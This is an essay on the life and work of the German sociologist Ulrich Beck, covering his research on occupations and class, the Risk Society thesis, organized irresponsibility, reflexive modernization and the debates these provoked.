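# Ulrich Beck: Life and Work of the Sociologist of Risk Society

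## Education and early research on work and class, 1944–1985

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist who argued that the success of modern industry produces dangers its own institutions cannot handle. His best-known book, *Risikogesellschaft* (1986, in English *Risk Society*), has appeared in more than 25 languages. Social Science Space's *The Author of Risk Society* (2015) quotes Craig Calhoun, then director of the London School of Economics, who counted the book among the rare ones that change how colleagues and students see their own work. Before that book, Beck spent well over a decade studying occupations, labour markets and class.

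Beck was born in May 1944 in Stolp, a Pomeranian town now in Poland. His family fled the advancing Soviet army when he was an infant and settled in Hanover, in the British zone of occupation. In 1961 he went to the United States for a year as an exchange student and earned a high-school diploma in Springfield, Minnesota. According to the curriculum vitae that LMU Munich publishes, he began a law degree at Freiburg in 1966, left after one term and moved to Munich. There he studied sociology, philosophy, psychology and political science on a scholarship from the German National Academic Foundation.

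Beck's teacher in Munich was Karl Martin Bolte (1925–2011), one of the sociologists who rebuilt the discipline in West Germany after the war. In *Soziologie als Lebenswerk und Lebensführung*, Kreckel (2012), a former assistant, traces Bolte's interest in sociology to the shock of realising, as a returning soldier in 1945, how far Nazi schooling had shaped his thinking. Bolte took from his own teacher, Gerhard Mackenroth, the view that people live among rules and routines whose foundations they seldom notice. Because people made these structures, exposing them can help to change them. But Mackenroth also taught that no researcher can see the whole of society, because every finding depends on the observer's standpoint.

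Beck's doctoral thesis, whose title translates as *Objectivity and Normativity: The Theory-Praxis Debate in Modern German and American Sociology*, dealt with a closely related problem. Objectivity here means that a finding holds regardless of the researcher's values, while normativity concerns what ought to be. Max Weber, a founder of German sociology, had argued that researchers may let their values guide which questions they ask but must not let them influence the answers. Critics in the 1960s replied that sociologists cannot step outside the society they study. The dispute matters in practice because advice to a ministry or a trade union needs a goal, and facts alone do not supply one. Obituaries usually date the doctorate to 1972, but LMU Munich lists the thesis as submitted in 1972 and the doctorate as awarded in 1974.

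### Occupations as bundles of skills

In 1972 Bolte and two colleagues secured funding from the German Research Foundation for a large Munich centre on occupations and the labour force, where Beck worked as a research fellow until 1979. Kreckel, who took part in the preparations, recalls that the group began with an economic and a historical idea of the division of labour but had no sociological concept of an occupation. For a time they used the awkward phrase "social accretions" of occupations, as though a job were a technical core to which pay and prestige were later added. Michael Brater and Beck instead asked how social interests form the occupation itself, and the group came to speak of the "social constitution" of occupations. The name "subject-related theory of occupations" first appeared in a 1977 publication.

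"Subject" in this phrase means the person. Hradil (2011) writes in *In memoriam Karl Martin Bolte* that the approach did not require interviews or the study of face-to-face encounters, and that Bolte supported statistical work just as much. Bolte wanted researchers to ask how a social structure shapes what people think and do, how people acting within it reinforce or change it, and which human interests gave rise to it. He regarded this as a perspective that sociologists of different theoretical schools could share.

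In *Soziale Ungleichheit*, Solga, Powell and Berger (2009) explain social inequality in general by comparing a metal fitter and an engineer who work on the same machine. The comparison also shows what the theory was meant to explain. The fitter usually earns less, even if the fitter is excellent and the engineer mediocre. The two also differ in working conditions, social standing and the risk of unemployment. These differences attach to the positions, so individual ability cannot account for them. The explanation lies in how each occupation combines skills. Suppose the fitter's training covers cutting, joining and reading technical drawings, while the engineer's degree covers mathematics, materials and design. A fitter who works out a better design on the shop floor has no certificate for that ability and cannot sell it as an engineer's without starting a second course of training from the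 beginning.

Bolte's questions also apply to the fitter. Training accustoms the fitter to working from other people's drawings. Fitters who defend their trade against semi-skilled competitors help to keep the package as it is, and the line between design and execution reflects the interests of the employers, trade bodies and professions that drew it. A school-leaver who chooses an apprenticeship therefore acquires a set of skills together with a likely income, a rank and a range of possible career moves. In 1978 Beck and Brater published a book on this link between the occupational division of labour and inequality.

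Beck developed the approach in his habilitation, the second, larger qualification that German universities traditionally require of future professors after the doctorate. He submitted the thesis, which remained unpublished, in 1978 and completed the procedure in 1979. Its title, *Social Reality as the Product of Social Labor*, states the general claim behind the work on occupations, that people produce the social order they live in, partly through how they organise work.

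Beck took up a chair at Münster in 1979 and another at Bamberg in 1981, where he stayed until 1992. From 1980 he also co-edited *Soziale Welt*, a leading German journal of sociology. Between 1981 and 1988 he directed a national research programme, again funded by the German Research Foundation, on what happens to social science when it is used outside the university. The programme examined the theme of his doctorate empirically. Its main finding, which Beck and his colleague Wolfgang Bonß set out in 1989, was that practitioners such as officials and managers adapt research rather than follow it like a recipe. They take pieces of it, reword them for their own purposes and in time treat them as common sense. A finding becomes harder to recognise as social science the more thoroughly they use it.

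### The 1983 essay

In *Jenseits von Stand und Klasse?*, Beck (1983) asked whether West Germans were already living "beyond status and class". The essay appeared in a volume on social inequality edited by Kreckel, followed by a reworked version in the magazine *Merkur* in 1984 and an English translation in 1987. According to Sighard Neckel, Beck organised his extensive findings on occupations and the labour market and combined them with recent social history to give a fascinating but contested picture of German society since the Empire.

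Beck's view of class came partly from Bolte. In the 1950s the sociologist Helmut Schelsky had declared West Germany a "levelled middle-class society". Bolte agreed that the boundaries between strata had blurred, but he saw a persistent top and bottom, and drew the status order as an onion with a thick middle. Beck started from the same two observations. The essay's 1994 revision, translated in Beck and Beck-Gernsheim's *Individualization* (2002), opens with the contradiction that research found hardly any change in the inequalities between large social groups, yet people had stopped perceiving these inequalities, or fighting over them, as matters of class.

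Beck argued that the distances between classes had stayed the same while their social meaning changed. He called this the "elevator effect", because the whole class society rides up a floor while everyone keeps the same relative place. In a hypothetical case, a worker earns 1,000 marks and a manager 3,000. If both incomes double, the ratio is still one to three, and the gap grows from 2,000 to 4,000 marks. A researcher could conclude that the income distribution had not essentially changed, but the worker may now be able to afford a car, a larger flat and a longer education for the children, and live a life less tied to the street, the pub and the workmates of the old neighbourhood.

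Beck saw the labour market as the driving force in dissolving those ties, which higher pay alone would not have done. It acts on people in three ways. Education takes them out of inherited ways of thinking and makes them pass examinations individually to earn their own certificates. Mobility moves them between jobs, towns and social circles. Competition sets people with similar training against one another, so that each has to advertise what is special about them, and it isolates them most where they have most in common. Beck called the overall process individualization. It releases people from the roles that class, family and gender once laid down, and it obliges them to plan their own lives.

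He contrasted this with the two classic theories of class. Marx thought capitalism uprooted workers from family, neighbourhood and trade, but expected shared impoverishment to unite them again. Beck replied that where wages rise and insurance covers sickness and unemployment, workers are still uprooted but do not unite. Weber thought that older customs and status cultures held people in similar market positions together. Beck accepted this for Germany up to the early 1950s, but argued that new housing estates, longer schooling and rising incomes then broke up the milieus that had sustained those customs. He explicitly limited his argument: individualization dissolves class cultures only where affluence and social protection reduce the risks of wage labour.

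In Beck's account, people released from a social milieu no longer relied on relatives and neighbours but depended instead on school certificates, employment contracts and entitlements to benefits. He expected an "individualized society of employees", which one would have to describe through labour law and social policy because shared tradition no longer defined it. In such a society, someone who loses a job along with thousands of others may experience it as a personal defect and look for a therapist before a trade union. Political loyalties also weaken. Beck imagined a member of the metalworkers' union who joins the neighbours in protest against aircraft noise and then votes conservative when an economic crisis looms.

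The essay's evidence is weaker than its account of the mechanism. Beck cited many interview studies in which people demanded control over their own money, time, living space and bodies. But he conceded that the search for self-fulfilment belonged mainly to younger, better-educated and more affluent people, while older and poorer groups held to the values of the 1950s. This concession matters because, if income and schooling determine who can live an individualized life, something very like class still divides people.

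### The dispute over class

Kieserling (2006), in *Klasse und Klassengesellschaft*, treats the essay as the starting point of the newer German debate on class. Much of the profession moved in Beck's direction during the 1980s, towards lifestyles and milieus. Humanistische Union's *Die neue Klassengesellschaft* calls this turn a "paradigm revolution", a phrase it takes from the sociologist Rainer Geißler. Geißler himself opposed the turn. In *Kein Abschied von Klasse und Schicht* ("No Farewell to Class and Stratum"), whose subtitle warns of "ideological dangers", Geißler (1996) accused sociologists absorbed in the variety of lifestyles of losing sight of the inequalities between top and bottom, and so helping to hide them.

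Education was the obvious test of Beck's thesis, since he had argued that it drives individualization. Geißler (2004), in *Die Illusion der Chancengleichheit im Bildungssystem*, argued that an illusion of equal chances had spread in Germany from the 1970s, until the international PISA tests of school pupils disturbed it. Workers' children remained rare at universities. Beck (2008), in *Jenseits von Klasse und Nation*, answered this kind of evidence with the elevator effect. Many workers' children went to university when the institutions expanded in the 1960s and 1970s. Their own children now study as well, but the statistics count them as the children of graduates. The class structure may therefore look more constant as more families rise.

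This is a good point about who is in each category, since a constant table does not prove that nobody moved. But it does not refute Geißler's objection, because a child whose parents are workers today still faces worse odds than a graduate's child, however many other families have left the working class. Beck also answered that migration had made the lower tiers of German schooling so diverse that a multi-ethnic working class was no longer a working class at all. That follows only if a class needs a common culture. If class is defined by a person's position in the labour market, workers who speak many languages can still belong to one class.

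Much of the disagreement is over this definition of class. Ulrich Beck meant a lived milieu with its own habits and loyalties, whereas many of his opponents meant a position that affects a person's chances whether or not the person notices. In *Jenseits von Klasse und Geschlecht*, an essay that grew out of a seminar paper, Petra Beck draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that people absorb the habits of their class so early that they mistake them for personal taste. We can therefore learn little about the effects of class from the fact that people no longer speak of it. She also notes that a "society of employees" leaves out employers and people without work. Ulrich Beck's argument partly withstands the first objection, because the decline of class loyalties has political consequences even if class still shapes careers, but it answers the second less well.

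Beck's elevator metaphor drew criticism. Jantzen and Rotermund, in *Aufstieg für alle*, observe that an elevator's passengers are passive, carried up in comfort by some other force instead of climbing stairs. The image therefore fits the general rise in prosperity better than it fits the examinations and job applications through which, by Beck's own account, individuals have to make their way. Later critics objected on factual grounds and proposed a paternoster instead, a chain of open cabins in which some people go up while others go down. Hradil, who had taken part in the Munich critique of class sociology, judged in 2011 that growing inequality had made some of that critique obsolete, though other points stood. He thought Bolte's onion would now have to be taller and slimmer, with a broader base, and that the lines between strata were becoming clearer again.

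Beck gave a partial reply to the paternoster criticism in a note to the revised essay. He wrote that poverty and unemployment now strike more people, but for limited periods, so that the same person may be secure at thirty and poor at forty. This describes downward movement without a permanent lower class, but it does not show that everyone runs the same risk of falling or recovers equally fast. The essay's own condition also counts against Beck's argument here, because if security dissolves class cultures, a long spell of insecurity could bring some of them back. Beck left this possibility open when he wrote that sharper social risks might make new class situations visible.

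In 2008 Beck rejected outright the idea that individualization meant the end of inequality. He wrote that the end of classes was the beginning of radicalized inequalities, and that his theory was one of crisis. He granted that the critic Will Atkinson was perhaps not wholly wrong to accuse him of refuting a caricature of class research. He also corrected his account of what caused individualization, since in 1983 he had credited education above all, and only later the welfare state. He found it ironic that workers had won the welfare state through class struggle and it then paid its benefits to individuals.

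He also proposed a new test, which was to look for individualization first in the law and only then in people's attitudes, because he argued that institutions impose it. His example was German marriage law. The civil code of 1900 let the husband decide all matters of married life, gave the wife his name and put her in charge of the household. From July 1977 the couple could choose either spouse's birth name and had to settle the housework by agreement. The change is easy to check and supports what Beck said about the family. It is much weaker evidence for what he said about class, because a statute can treat every spouse as an individual while the fitter's children and the engineer's children still go to different schools.

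## Risk Society and the debate it started, 1986–1994

Beck completed the preface to *Risikogesellschaft* in Bamberg in April 1986. On 26 April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. Around 50 people died of radiation poisoning and several thousand more of the long-term effects, and wind and rain carried radioactive material over large parts of Europe. In May Beck added a second preface about the accident, placed before the first, and Suhrkamp published the book on 25 September. Veit Braun and Vicky Kluzik give this chronology in Soziopolis' *Beck to the Future* (2026), an essay for the book's fortieth anniversary. Journalists have often got it wrong. *Ein strategisch inszenierter Irrtum*, Zielcke's 2011 interview with Beck, dates publication to a few weeks before the accident, while the business magazine brand eins (2001) says Beck wrote the book shortly after it. Beck wrote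 the main text without knowing of the accident, but the book's first readers had already lived through it.

The first printing sold out quickly. In their introduction to the English translation, *Risk Society* (1992), the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne put German sales at about 60,000 copies in five years, a figure few post-war works of social science other than textbooks had reached. The historian Gabriele Metzler counted 19 German editions by 2010, and Braun and Kluzik counted 25 by 2026. Sources differ on how many languages the book has been translated into. Some give more than 25, while Braun and Kluzik, following *Der Spiegel*, give 35.

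### From wealth to risk

In Beck's account, people in industrial society fight mainly over shares of wealth, such as wages, schooling and property. This changes as welfare states reduce hunger and obvious need, because people then have less reason to put up with the harm that industry does. Meanwhile, that harm grows. Politics then also has to deal with how the dangers are distributed. Beck dated the start of this transition in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, but wrote that the country was not yet a risk society because the old and new conflicts overlapped.

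Beck knew that danger was not new. The risks Columbus took were personal. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes, but anyone could smell the river. Beck attributed such hazards to too little hygiene and modern ones to too much production. Modern hazards usually escape the senses, so a mother cannot taste the pesticide residues in her milk. She learns of them from a laboratory, and she needs a theory to connect them with a chemical factory and the European Community's farming rules.

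Chernobyl fitted this description closely. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* ("The Disempowerment of the Senses"), a February 1987 essay for a trade-union monthly, Beck asked what West Germans would have noticed if the weather services had failed, the media had kept silent and the experts had not quarrelled. His answer was nothing. The lettuce in the fields was as green and crisp as ever, but its owners could not sell it. It hardly mattered to them whether it was contaminated or people merely believed it was, because the price collapsed either way. The cloud drifted over borders that two military blocs guarded with armies of millions. Beck concluded that in nuclear matters there were no longer any "others" whose misfortune one could watch from a distance.

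A lasting objection to the book, made by Metzler (2010) in *Demokratisierung des Risikos?*, is that Beck hardly discusses whether risks exist objectively or whether societies construct them. He stated his position more clearly after 1986. In the same 1987 essay, he separated three things: the danger itself, the picture of it that ministries, media and experts produce, and what ordinary people come to believe. Each can change without the others, so public alarm can fade while the caesium stays in the soil. He went further in his next book, *Gegengifte* (1988), where, according to the German survey of risk research *Riskante Technologien*, he clearly set himself apart from a "cultural relativism" about hazards. The survey places him at the opposite end of the field from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who explained fears about technology by the culture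 of those who hold them.

### Who bears the risks?

Beck expected dangers to return sooner or later to the people who cause or profit from them, and he called this the boomerang effect. He contrasted such dangers with poverty in his best-known sentence, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." West German farmers raised their use of artificial fertilizer from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983. Grain yields doubled but potato yields rose by only a fifth, while the soil lost fertility and useful species disappeared. The effect can also extend to property, since land near a new power station loses value although its owner keeps the title.

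The slogan overstates Beck's argument. A few pages earlier he wrote that wealth accumulates at the top and risks at the bottom, that cheap housing stands next to the factories, and that educated people with money can buy cleaner food. He also argued that extreme poverty and extreme risk attract each other worldwide, citing the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India. He claimed that private ways of escaping risk narrow as the dangers grow. A rich household can choose its vegetables, but it shares its water supply and air with everyone else. Chernobyl supports his argument that risks cross borders. It is much weaker support for the boomerang effect, because the Bavarian farmers who lost their lettuce had neither built the reactor nor profited from it. Beck himself noted that other firms even gained, because frightened shoppers bought powdered milk and frozen vegetables.

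In a 1987 review quoted by Metzler, the sociologist Hartmut Esser asked whose life the book describes. Beck had thanked the landscape above Lake Starnberg, near Munich, where he wrote much of the text outdoors. Esser thought the chapters on individualization reflected the world of people who search for self-fulfilment or can write about the world's troubles beside a glittering lake. He argued that most people had to cope with concrete everyday shortages and were less concerned about risks they knew only from the media. The objection is a good one, and Beck had already conceded part of it in his essay on class, where he wrote that the search for self-fulfilment was most common among the young, educated and affluent. It applies less to the chapters on pollution, because dirty air is a concrete everyday problem for a family living beside a lead smelter. Looking back, Metzler called Beck's forecast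 of a democratization of risks and opportunities a half-truth, since family background and education still shape inequality in Germany.

### The authority of science

Beck thought that scientists lost their monopoly on deciding what is rational, even though people could know the new dangers only through science. His best example was West German parents whose children suffered attacks of pseudo-croup, a barking cough with shortness of breath. Studies had linked the attacks to short-term sulphur dioxide levels of 200 micrograms per cubic metre. German rules allowed twice that level, four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable. Officials also averaged readings from polluted districts with those from leafy ones, so that the result stayed under the limit. The parents answered that their children were not getting sick from the average value.

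This rests on an argument about two kinds of error. A scientist who announces a link that later proves false loses reputation, and therefore waits for strong evidence. For the people exposed, the worse mistake is to treat a real danger as unproven. The stricter the standard of proof, the fewer risks the authorities recognise and the longer the exposure continues. Measurement cannot determine how to weigh the two errors, because that depends on what people are willing to accept. Lash and Wynne add a British example in which the experts also had their facts wrong. Government advisers, mostly toxicologists, declared a herbicide safe if farm workers used it under the correct conditions. The workers knew that labels went missing, that protective clothing was often inadequate and that nobody waited for the right weather.

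Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, for far longer than scientists had predicted. Many sheep farmers suspected the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield, but interviews showed that they hesitated to say so because their sons, daughters and friends worked there. Lash and Wynne concluded that public silence about a technology need not mean trust. The case also shows that a conflict over risk does not have to set experts against the public, since here it arose within families.

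Beck also made the more radical claim that facts are answers to questions that could have been asked differently, and that science had become both indispensable and incapable of truth. Metzler cites the reviews by Esser and by the sociologist Hans Joas (1988) for the objection that Beck gave up science's claim to truth too easily. The objection is reasonable, because if another institute simply produces another reality, Beck has no grounds for believing the measurements in his own book. This matters for the dying forests, one of his main examples. West German forests did not die on the scale many people feared in the early 1980s, but power stations also cut their sulphur emissions sharply in the meantime. Only further research can show whether the cuts saved the forests or the alarm was false.

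Beck's practical proposals were more moderate than his statements about truth. In 1987 he called for institutions in which chemists would challenge other chemists, and medical experts other medical experts, so that outsiders could judge what was being developed. He also wanted employees to have a right to criticise their own firm's technology, comparable to the right to strike. These proposals would be pointless if no expert could be more right than another.

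### Subpolitics and power

Recognising a risk also changes who makes political decisions. Parliaments vote on laws and budgets, but companies and laboratories decide, without a vote, which substances and machines will exist. For a long time people accepted this as progress, and the state dealt with the consequences afterwards. Once the consequences become a public issue, so do the decisions that led to them, and courts, citizens' groups, journalists and dissenting experts try to influence those decisions. Beck used the term "subpolitics" for this politics outside parliament and government. It covers both the company that builds a plant and the people who protest against it. He observed that in the conflict over the nuclear fuel reprocessing plant under construction in Bavaria, citizens and state authorities confronted each other directly while employers and unions looked on.

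According to Metzler, Beck saw this as evidence of democracy's success, not as a danger to it. Joas and Esser also criticised the lack of an account of power. The omission matters because a chemical company and a parents' group both engage in subpolitics but have very unequal means. Christoph Lau, who had discussed the manuscript with Beck, filled part of the gap in *Neue Risiken und gesellschaftliche Konflikte* (1991), a chapter in a volume that Beck published on the debate. Lau treated arguments over risk as hidden struggles over scarce goods. A limit value determines how many people count as harmed, and a finding about causes determines which firm pays and which discipline receives research money. The main weapon in these struggles is recognised knowledge, as the strike was in conflicts over wages. Lau's account explains why a firm would finance its own studies, but it leaves open how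 a poor neighbourhood could afford to do so.

Lau also took up a distinction associated with Niklas Luhmann, the leading systems theorist in German sociology. Luhmann called a possible loss a risk when people attribute it to their own decision, and a danger when they attribute it to something outside their control. A reactor accident is thus a risk for the operator and a danger for the neighbours. Metzler criticised Beck for not separating the two words, and the English text supports this criticism. In one passage Beck defines risk as a systematic way of dealing with hazards that modernization produces. On the next page he says that by risks he means above all radioactivity, which is a hazard, not a way of dealing with one. Lau gave the best defence of the looser usage. He wrote that the new risks are a mixed form, since they come from human decisions yet strike the victims with the anonymity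 of a natural disaster. That description is fair, but it can't be stated without Luhmann's distinction.

Metzler concluded overall that the book offers no rigorous, self-contained theory: its three lines of argument, on risk, individualization and reflexive modernization, are only loosely connected, and the evidence is often vague. Beck had admitted as much in his preface, which announces a "projective social theory" without "any methodological safeguards" and compares his approach to that of an observer around 1800 looking for an industrial age that has barely begun. He invited readers to take the chapters in any order, but added that this did not exempt the book from objections. The admission excuses missing statistics about the future, but it is a weaker excuse for claims about the West Germany of 1986, which he could have checked. Looking back on more than ten years of debate in *Retorno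 a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»*, Beck (2000) held that the pillars of the theory still stood and that its global side had grown stronger.

Rainer Erd, reviewing *Risk Society* in October 1986, already ranked it as a standard work of post-war sociology. Karl Otto Hondrich wrote in *Der Spiegel* in May 1987 that it was still an optimistic design, because Beck saw no way out of the risk society except forward.

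### Organized irresponsibility

People remember *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes") for the idea in its subtitle, *Die organisierte Unverantwortlichkeit*, or organized irresponsibility. The English version, *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, devotes a chapter to the idea under the heading "Industrial Fatalism". Beck starts from the puzzle that modern states have more environmental laws and agencies than any before them, yet hardly anyone is held responsible for the damage.

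Beck found the explanation in the rules themselves. Suppose four factories in a valley emit the same dust and many residents fall ill. A court that wants one identifiable culprit asks whether a particular resident would have stayed healthy without factory A. The resident would probably have fallen ill anyway, because B, C and D would have gone on emitting, so the court clears A. It clears the other three for the same reason, although together the four caused the illness. A factory that kept within its legal limit can also show an official permit for its share. Every additional polluter makes it harder to convict any of them. Beck's example was a lead-crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Nobody disputed that it had polluted the town, but three other glassworks nearby emitted the same substances, which helped the defence.

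Beck's word "organized" does not imply that managers and officials conspire, and most of them may do their jobs conscientiously. He had described the pattern in 1986 with the example of poisoned soil. Farmers point to the European rules that force them to overproduce, the chemical industry points to its licences, and the authorities point to their scientific advisers, who do not farm the land themselves. Beck called this a general complicity matched by a general lack of responsibility. In the interview with Zielcke he added that those in charge can hide behind existing legal norms.

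Beck also argued that industrial societies had learned to live with accidents by calculating their frequency and compensating the victims, but that nuclear plants were neither privately insured nor insurable. This was too strong, because pools of private insurers have covered reactors up to fixed amounts since the 1950s. But no private insurer covers the full loss from a major accident, which supports a weaker version of his claim.

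Some courts found ways around organized irresponsibility. Beck himself reported that Japanese judges accepted statistical correlations between pollution and disease as proof of cause, and ordered companies to pay large sums. German lawyers were looking for similar solutions. Teubner (1995), in *Unsichtbare Cupola*, described environmental lawyers who had lost faith in tracing harm to individual causes. They tried reversing the burden of proof, so that the firm had to show its innocence, or market-share liability, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its sales. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1995) ruled in a case about toxic wood preservatives that judges may find a causal link to illness even when scientists disagree about it. These changes count against reading Beck's thesis as a law of modern society, but they support his diagnosis, since lawyers would hardly have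 needed them if the older rules had worked. The diagnosis fits diffuse pollution best. Chernobyl had one known source, and the obstacle for a Bavarian farmer was that he had no practical way of suing a Soviet power station.

### Work, family and love

Beck owed much of his thinking about private life to Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim (1946–2025), the sociologist he married in 1975. Like him, she studied in Munich, where she took her doctorate in 1973 with a thesis on the sociology of knowledge. She then turned to research on women, publishing a book on the division of the labour market by sex in 1976 and, in 1980, *Das halbierte Leben* ("The Halved Life"), on work as a man's world and family as a woman's. Her 1987 habilitation was a social history of motherhood and the falling birth rate. Metzler notes clear parallels between these studies and *Risikogesellschaft*, and in its preface Beck thanked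 Beck-Gernsheim for "ideas mutually lived through".

Beck-Gernsheim had observed that a demanding career is work for one and a half people, because it depends on someone at home who cooks, raises the children and moves house when the employer requires it. Beck built this into his theory of modernity. Industrial society promised that birth would no longer determine a person's place in life, yet being born a girl still determined who did the housework. He called these gender roles "feudal" and concluded that industrial society had only ever been half modern. When women gain education and incomes of their own, they claim a principle society already professes, and the family built on the old roles begins to break up.

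The couple's joint book, *Das ganz normale Chaos der Liebe* (1990, in English *The Normal Chaos of Love*), applies this to daily life. For example, a teacher in Munich whose husband was offered a post in Hamburg would once have followed him. Now one of them has to give up a career whether they move or stay, so they have to negotiate. Couples also negotiate over the washing, when to have a child and whether to marry at all. The labour market requires each partner to be as free to move as a single person, which neither can be while also meeting the needs of the family. They experience the resulting quarrel as a failure of character or affection, although millions of other couples are having the same one. As religion, class and neighbourhood lose their influence, people also expect love to give their lives meaning. Love therefore becomes more important as it becomes harder to sustain, which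 explains why people can divorce in large numbers and still look for a partner.

Esser's question applies here too, because a couple with two careers has a conflict that a couple with one badly paid job may never face. But a cashier and a bus driver on different shifts also have to decide who collects their child, and they have less money to solve the problem.

### Three meanings of "reflexive"

By 1990 the term "reflexive modernization" had spread well beyond Beck's readers, and the German Sociological Association alluded to it in the title of its congress that year. Scott Lash had first encountered it at a Berlin colloquium in 1987. Meanwhile, in Britain, Anthony Giddens had reached similar themes largely independently. Beck, Giddens and Lash published *Reflexive Modernization* together in 1994. In *Scott Lash remembers Ulrich Beck*, Lash said that Beck's ideas clearly drove the book, but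 the three used the word "reflexive" in different senses.

Beck used "reflexive" to mean self-confrontation. Industrial societies produce side effects that their institutions cannot absorb, and these effects undermine the institutions whether or not anyone understands what is happening. This is something like a reflex, and Beck distinguished it from reflection, which is conscious thought. He had not kept the two apart in 1986, since he also wrote that modernization was "becoming its own theme", which requires people to think and talk about it. The stricter definition of 1994 is clearer, and it makes his theory more pessimistic, because a society can undermine its own foundations without learning anything.

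Giddens's account centres on knowledge. People in modern societies continually examine what they do in the light of new information and alter it accordingly. For example, people about to marry know that divorce is common, and this knowledge affects whether and how they marry, which changes the institution that sociologists will study next. Giddens had earlier called this exchange between sociology and everyday life the "double hermeneutic". Beck had found something similar in the 1980s, when officials and managers absorbed social research until they took it for common sense. But Beck thought that what people overlook or do not want to know plays a larger role than what they know. He later devoted a chapter of *World Risk Society*, "Knowledge or Unawareness?", to this difference from Giddens.

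Lash thought that Beck and Giddens relied too heavily on knowledge and calculation. He argued that people also orient themselves through music, images, style and taste, which he called aesthetic reflexivity. A teenager may find a way of life through a kind of music, for example, without consulting an expert or assessing a risk. Lash based this idea on Kant's account of aesthetic judgement, in which a person judges a particular thing without already having a general rule. He also brought Esser's objection into the theory by asking why some people have the means to shape their own lives while others do not, and wrote of "reflexivity winners" and losers.

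The difference between Beck and Giddens affects what to expect after a disaster. In Giddens's view, new information normally changes behaviour, for better or worse. In Beck's view, the damage comes first, and people may respond with reform, indifference or a search for scapegoats. Beck did not specify in his theory which response to expect under which conditions. Only empirical research could fill that gap, and a large research centre in Munich attempted to do so from 1999.

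## Munich, London and the turn to a global sociology, 1992–2009

In 1992 Beck moved from Bamberg to a chair of sociology at LMU Munich, which he held until 2014. He was also a research professor in Cardiff from 1995 to 1997. In 1997 Giddens, as director of the London School of Economics (LSE), created a scheme for visiting "Centennial Professors", and Calhoun recalls that Beck was among the first to join it. Also in 1997, Beck began editing a book series on "second modernity" for Suhrkamp. According to LMU Munich, Cambridge offered him its chair of sociology in 2005 as Giddens's successor, but he stayed in Munich.

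### Citizen work

Between 1995 and 1997 Beck also sat on the Commission for Future Questions, which the states of Bavaria and Saxony set up at a time of high unemployment. He had written in 1986 that secure full-time jobs would give way to flexible and patchy employment, and he now proposed *Bürgerarbeit*, or citizen work, to give people income and recognition between jobs. Volunteers would take on projects that neither the market nor the state provided, such as sitting with the dying or helping homeless people, and a local organiser would run each project. Participants who needed an income would receive "citizen money" at roughly the level of social assistance, and the employment office would no longer count them as unemployed. Beck insisted that the money was a reward and not a wage, and that nobody should have to take part.

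The scheme could displace ordinary jobs, because a town that can send volunteers to a care home for the price of social assistance has a reason not to hire another nurse. Beck's premise that paid work would run short also proved wrong in Germany, where the number of people in work rose from about 38 million in 1997 to about 45 million in 2019. However, much of the growth was in the part-time jobs he had predicted.

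### The research centre

Beck's largest project in these years was Collaborative Research Centre 536, "Reflexive Modernization", which ran from 1 July 1999 to 30 June 2009 with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG). The DFG's *SFB 536* lists LMU Munich as the applicant, with the Technical University of Munich, the University of Augsburg and the university of the German armed forces in Munich as participants. Beck was its spokesperson except between 2006 and 2008, when the political scientist Edgar Grande took over. The teams included sociologists, social psychologists, political scientists, historians, philosophers and lawyers.

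LMU Munich's *Research Program ‘Reflexive Modernization’* groups the twenty research projects into three areas. Researchers in the first area studied knowledge, especially how institutions decide when scientists disagree or do not know. In the second, they followed individuals through careers, couples and circles of friends. The third covered firms, trade unions, governments and national memory.

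A project in the second area, under Jutta Allmendinger and Werner Schneider, looked at money in couples with two careers. In the older arrangement, money belonged to the world of work and love to the home. According to Soziale Welt's *Abstracts* (2005), the couples sorted their money into mine, yours and ours, and created a "relationship money" that belonged to both spheres. The researchers also saw the first signs that self-discipline by both partners was replacing the husband's control, though with unequal consequences for women and men. This supports what Beck and Beck-Gernsheim had written about constant negotiation.

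Peter Wehling, Willy Viehöver and Reiner Keller examined four disputes over where nature ends and society begins: doping, genetically modified food, climate change and the beginning of human life. Sports officials, for example, need to distinguish a trained body from a manipulated one. Beck and Christoph Lau, who led the project on this boundary, wrote that laboratories could often no longer detect the difference, and that genetic doping would make such undetectable cases normal. Officials still have to decide who may compete. Wehling and his colleagues found only fragile, improvised rules in such cases, and left open whether anyone could restore a firm boundary.

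In *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung*, Beck and Lau (2005) asked how institutions should decide when it was no longer clear whether the climate was changing naturally or through human action. Climate change turned out to be a poor example of such uncertainty, because more research made the line between nature and society sharper. Climate scientists were already moving towards an answer, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called the human influence unequivocal.

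A third group, Michael Heinlein, Daniel Levy and Natan Sznaider, analysed the political debate about compensation for people the Nazis had forced to work. They found that Germans were making room in their national memory for victims from other countries, and that others reacted by turning back to German victims. They also concluded that conscious reflection was becoming more important. In Beck's dispute with Giddens, this suggests that Beck's account, which was built on side effects, needed some of Giddens's as well.

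### Either/or and both/and

Beck and Lau used the findings to restate the theory. In their account, first modernity developed in Europe and North America from the mid-nineteenth century and peaked in the 1960s. Its main institutions, including the nation-state, the large industrial firm, the nuclear family and the welfare state, supported one another and all relied on "either/or" distinctions. An activity was work or leisure, a household was a family or it was not, and a country was at war or at peace. These distinctions determined who was responsible for what. For example, nobody has to pay for a natural flood, but the owner of a badly built dam has to pay for a flood it causes.

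In second modernity, "both/and" increasingly overlays these distinctions. Doctors may use one definition of death for organ transplants and another elsewhere in medicine, although they once expected science to supply a single answer. German law generally forbids abortion but permits it under certain conditions, which depend partly on how the pregnant woman sees her situation. Beck and Lau listed eight ways of handling such ambiguity. One was a free-for-all in which every option counts equally, but they did not find it in pure form in any field they studied.

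They used this result against postmodern theorists, who in their view saw boundaries dissolving but overlooked that institutions still have to draw them. A family court, for example, must decide which of several "grandparents" may see a child. The less it can rely on an accepted definition of the family, the more decisions it has to make, and the more provisional each one is. Beck and Lau made a similar point against the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wanted to give up the division between nature and society. They replied that without any such division, people would be responsible for everything or for nothing.

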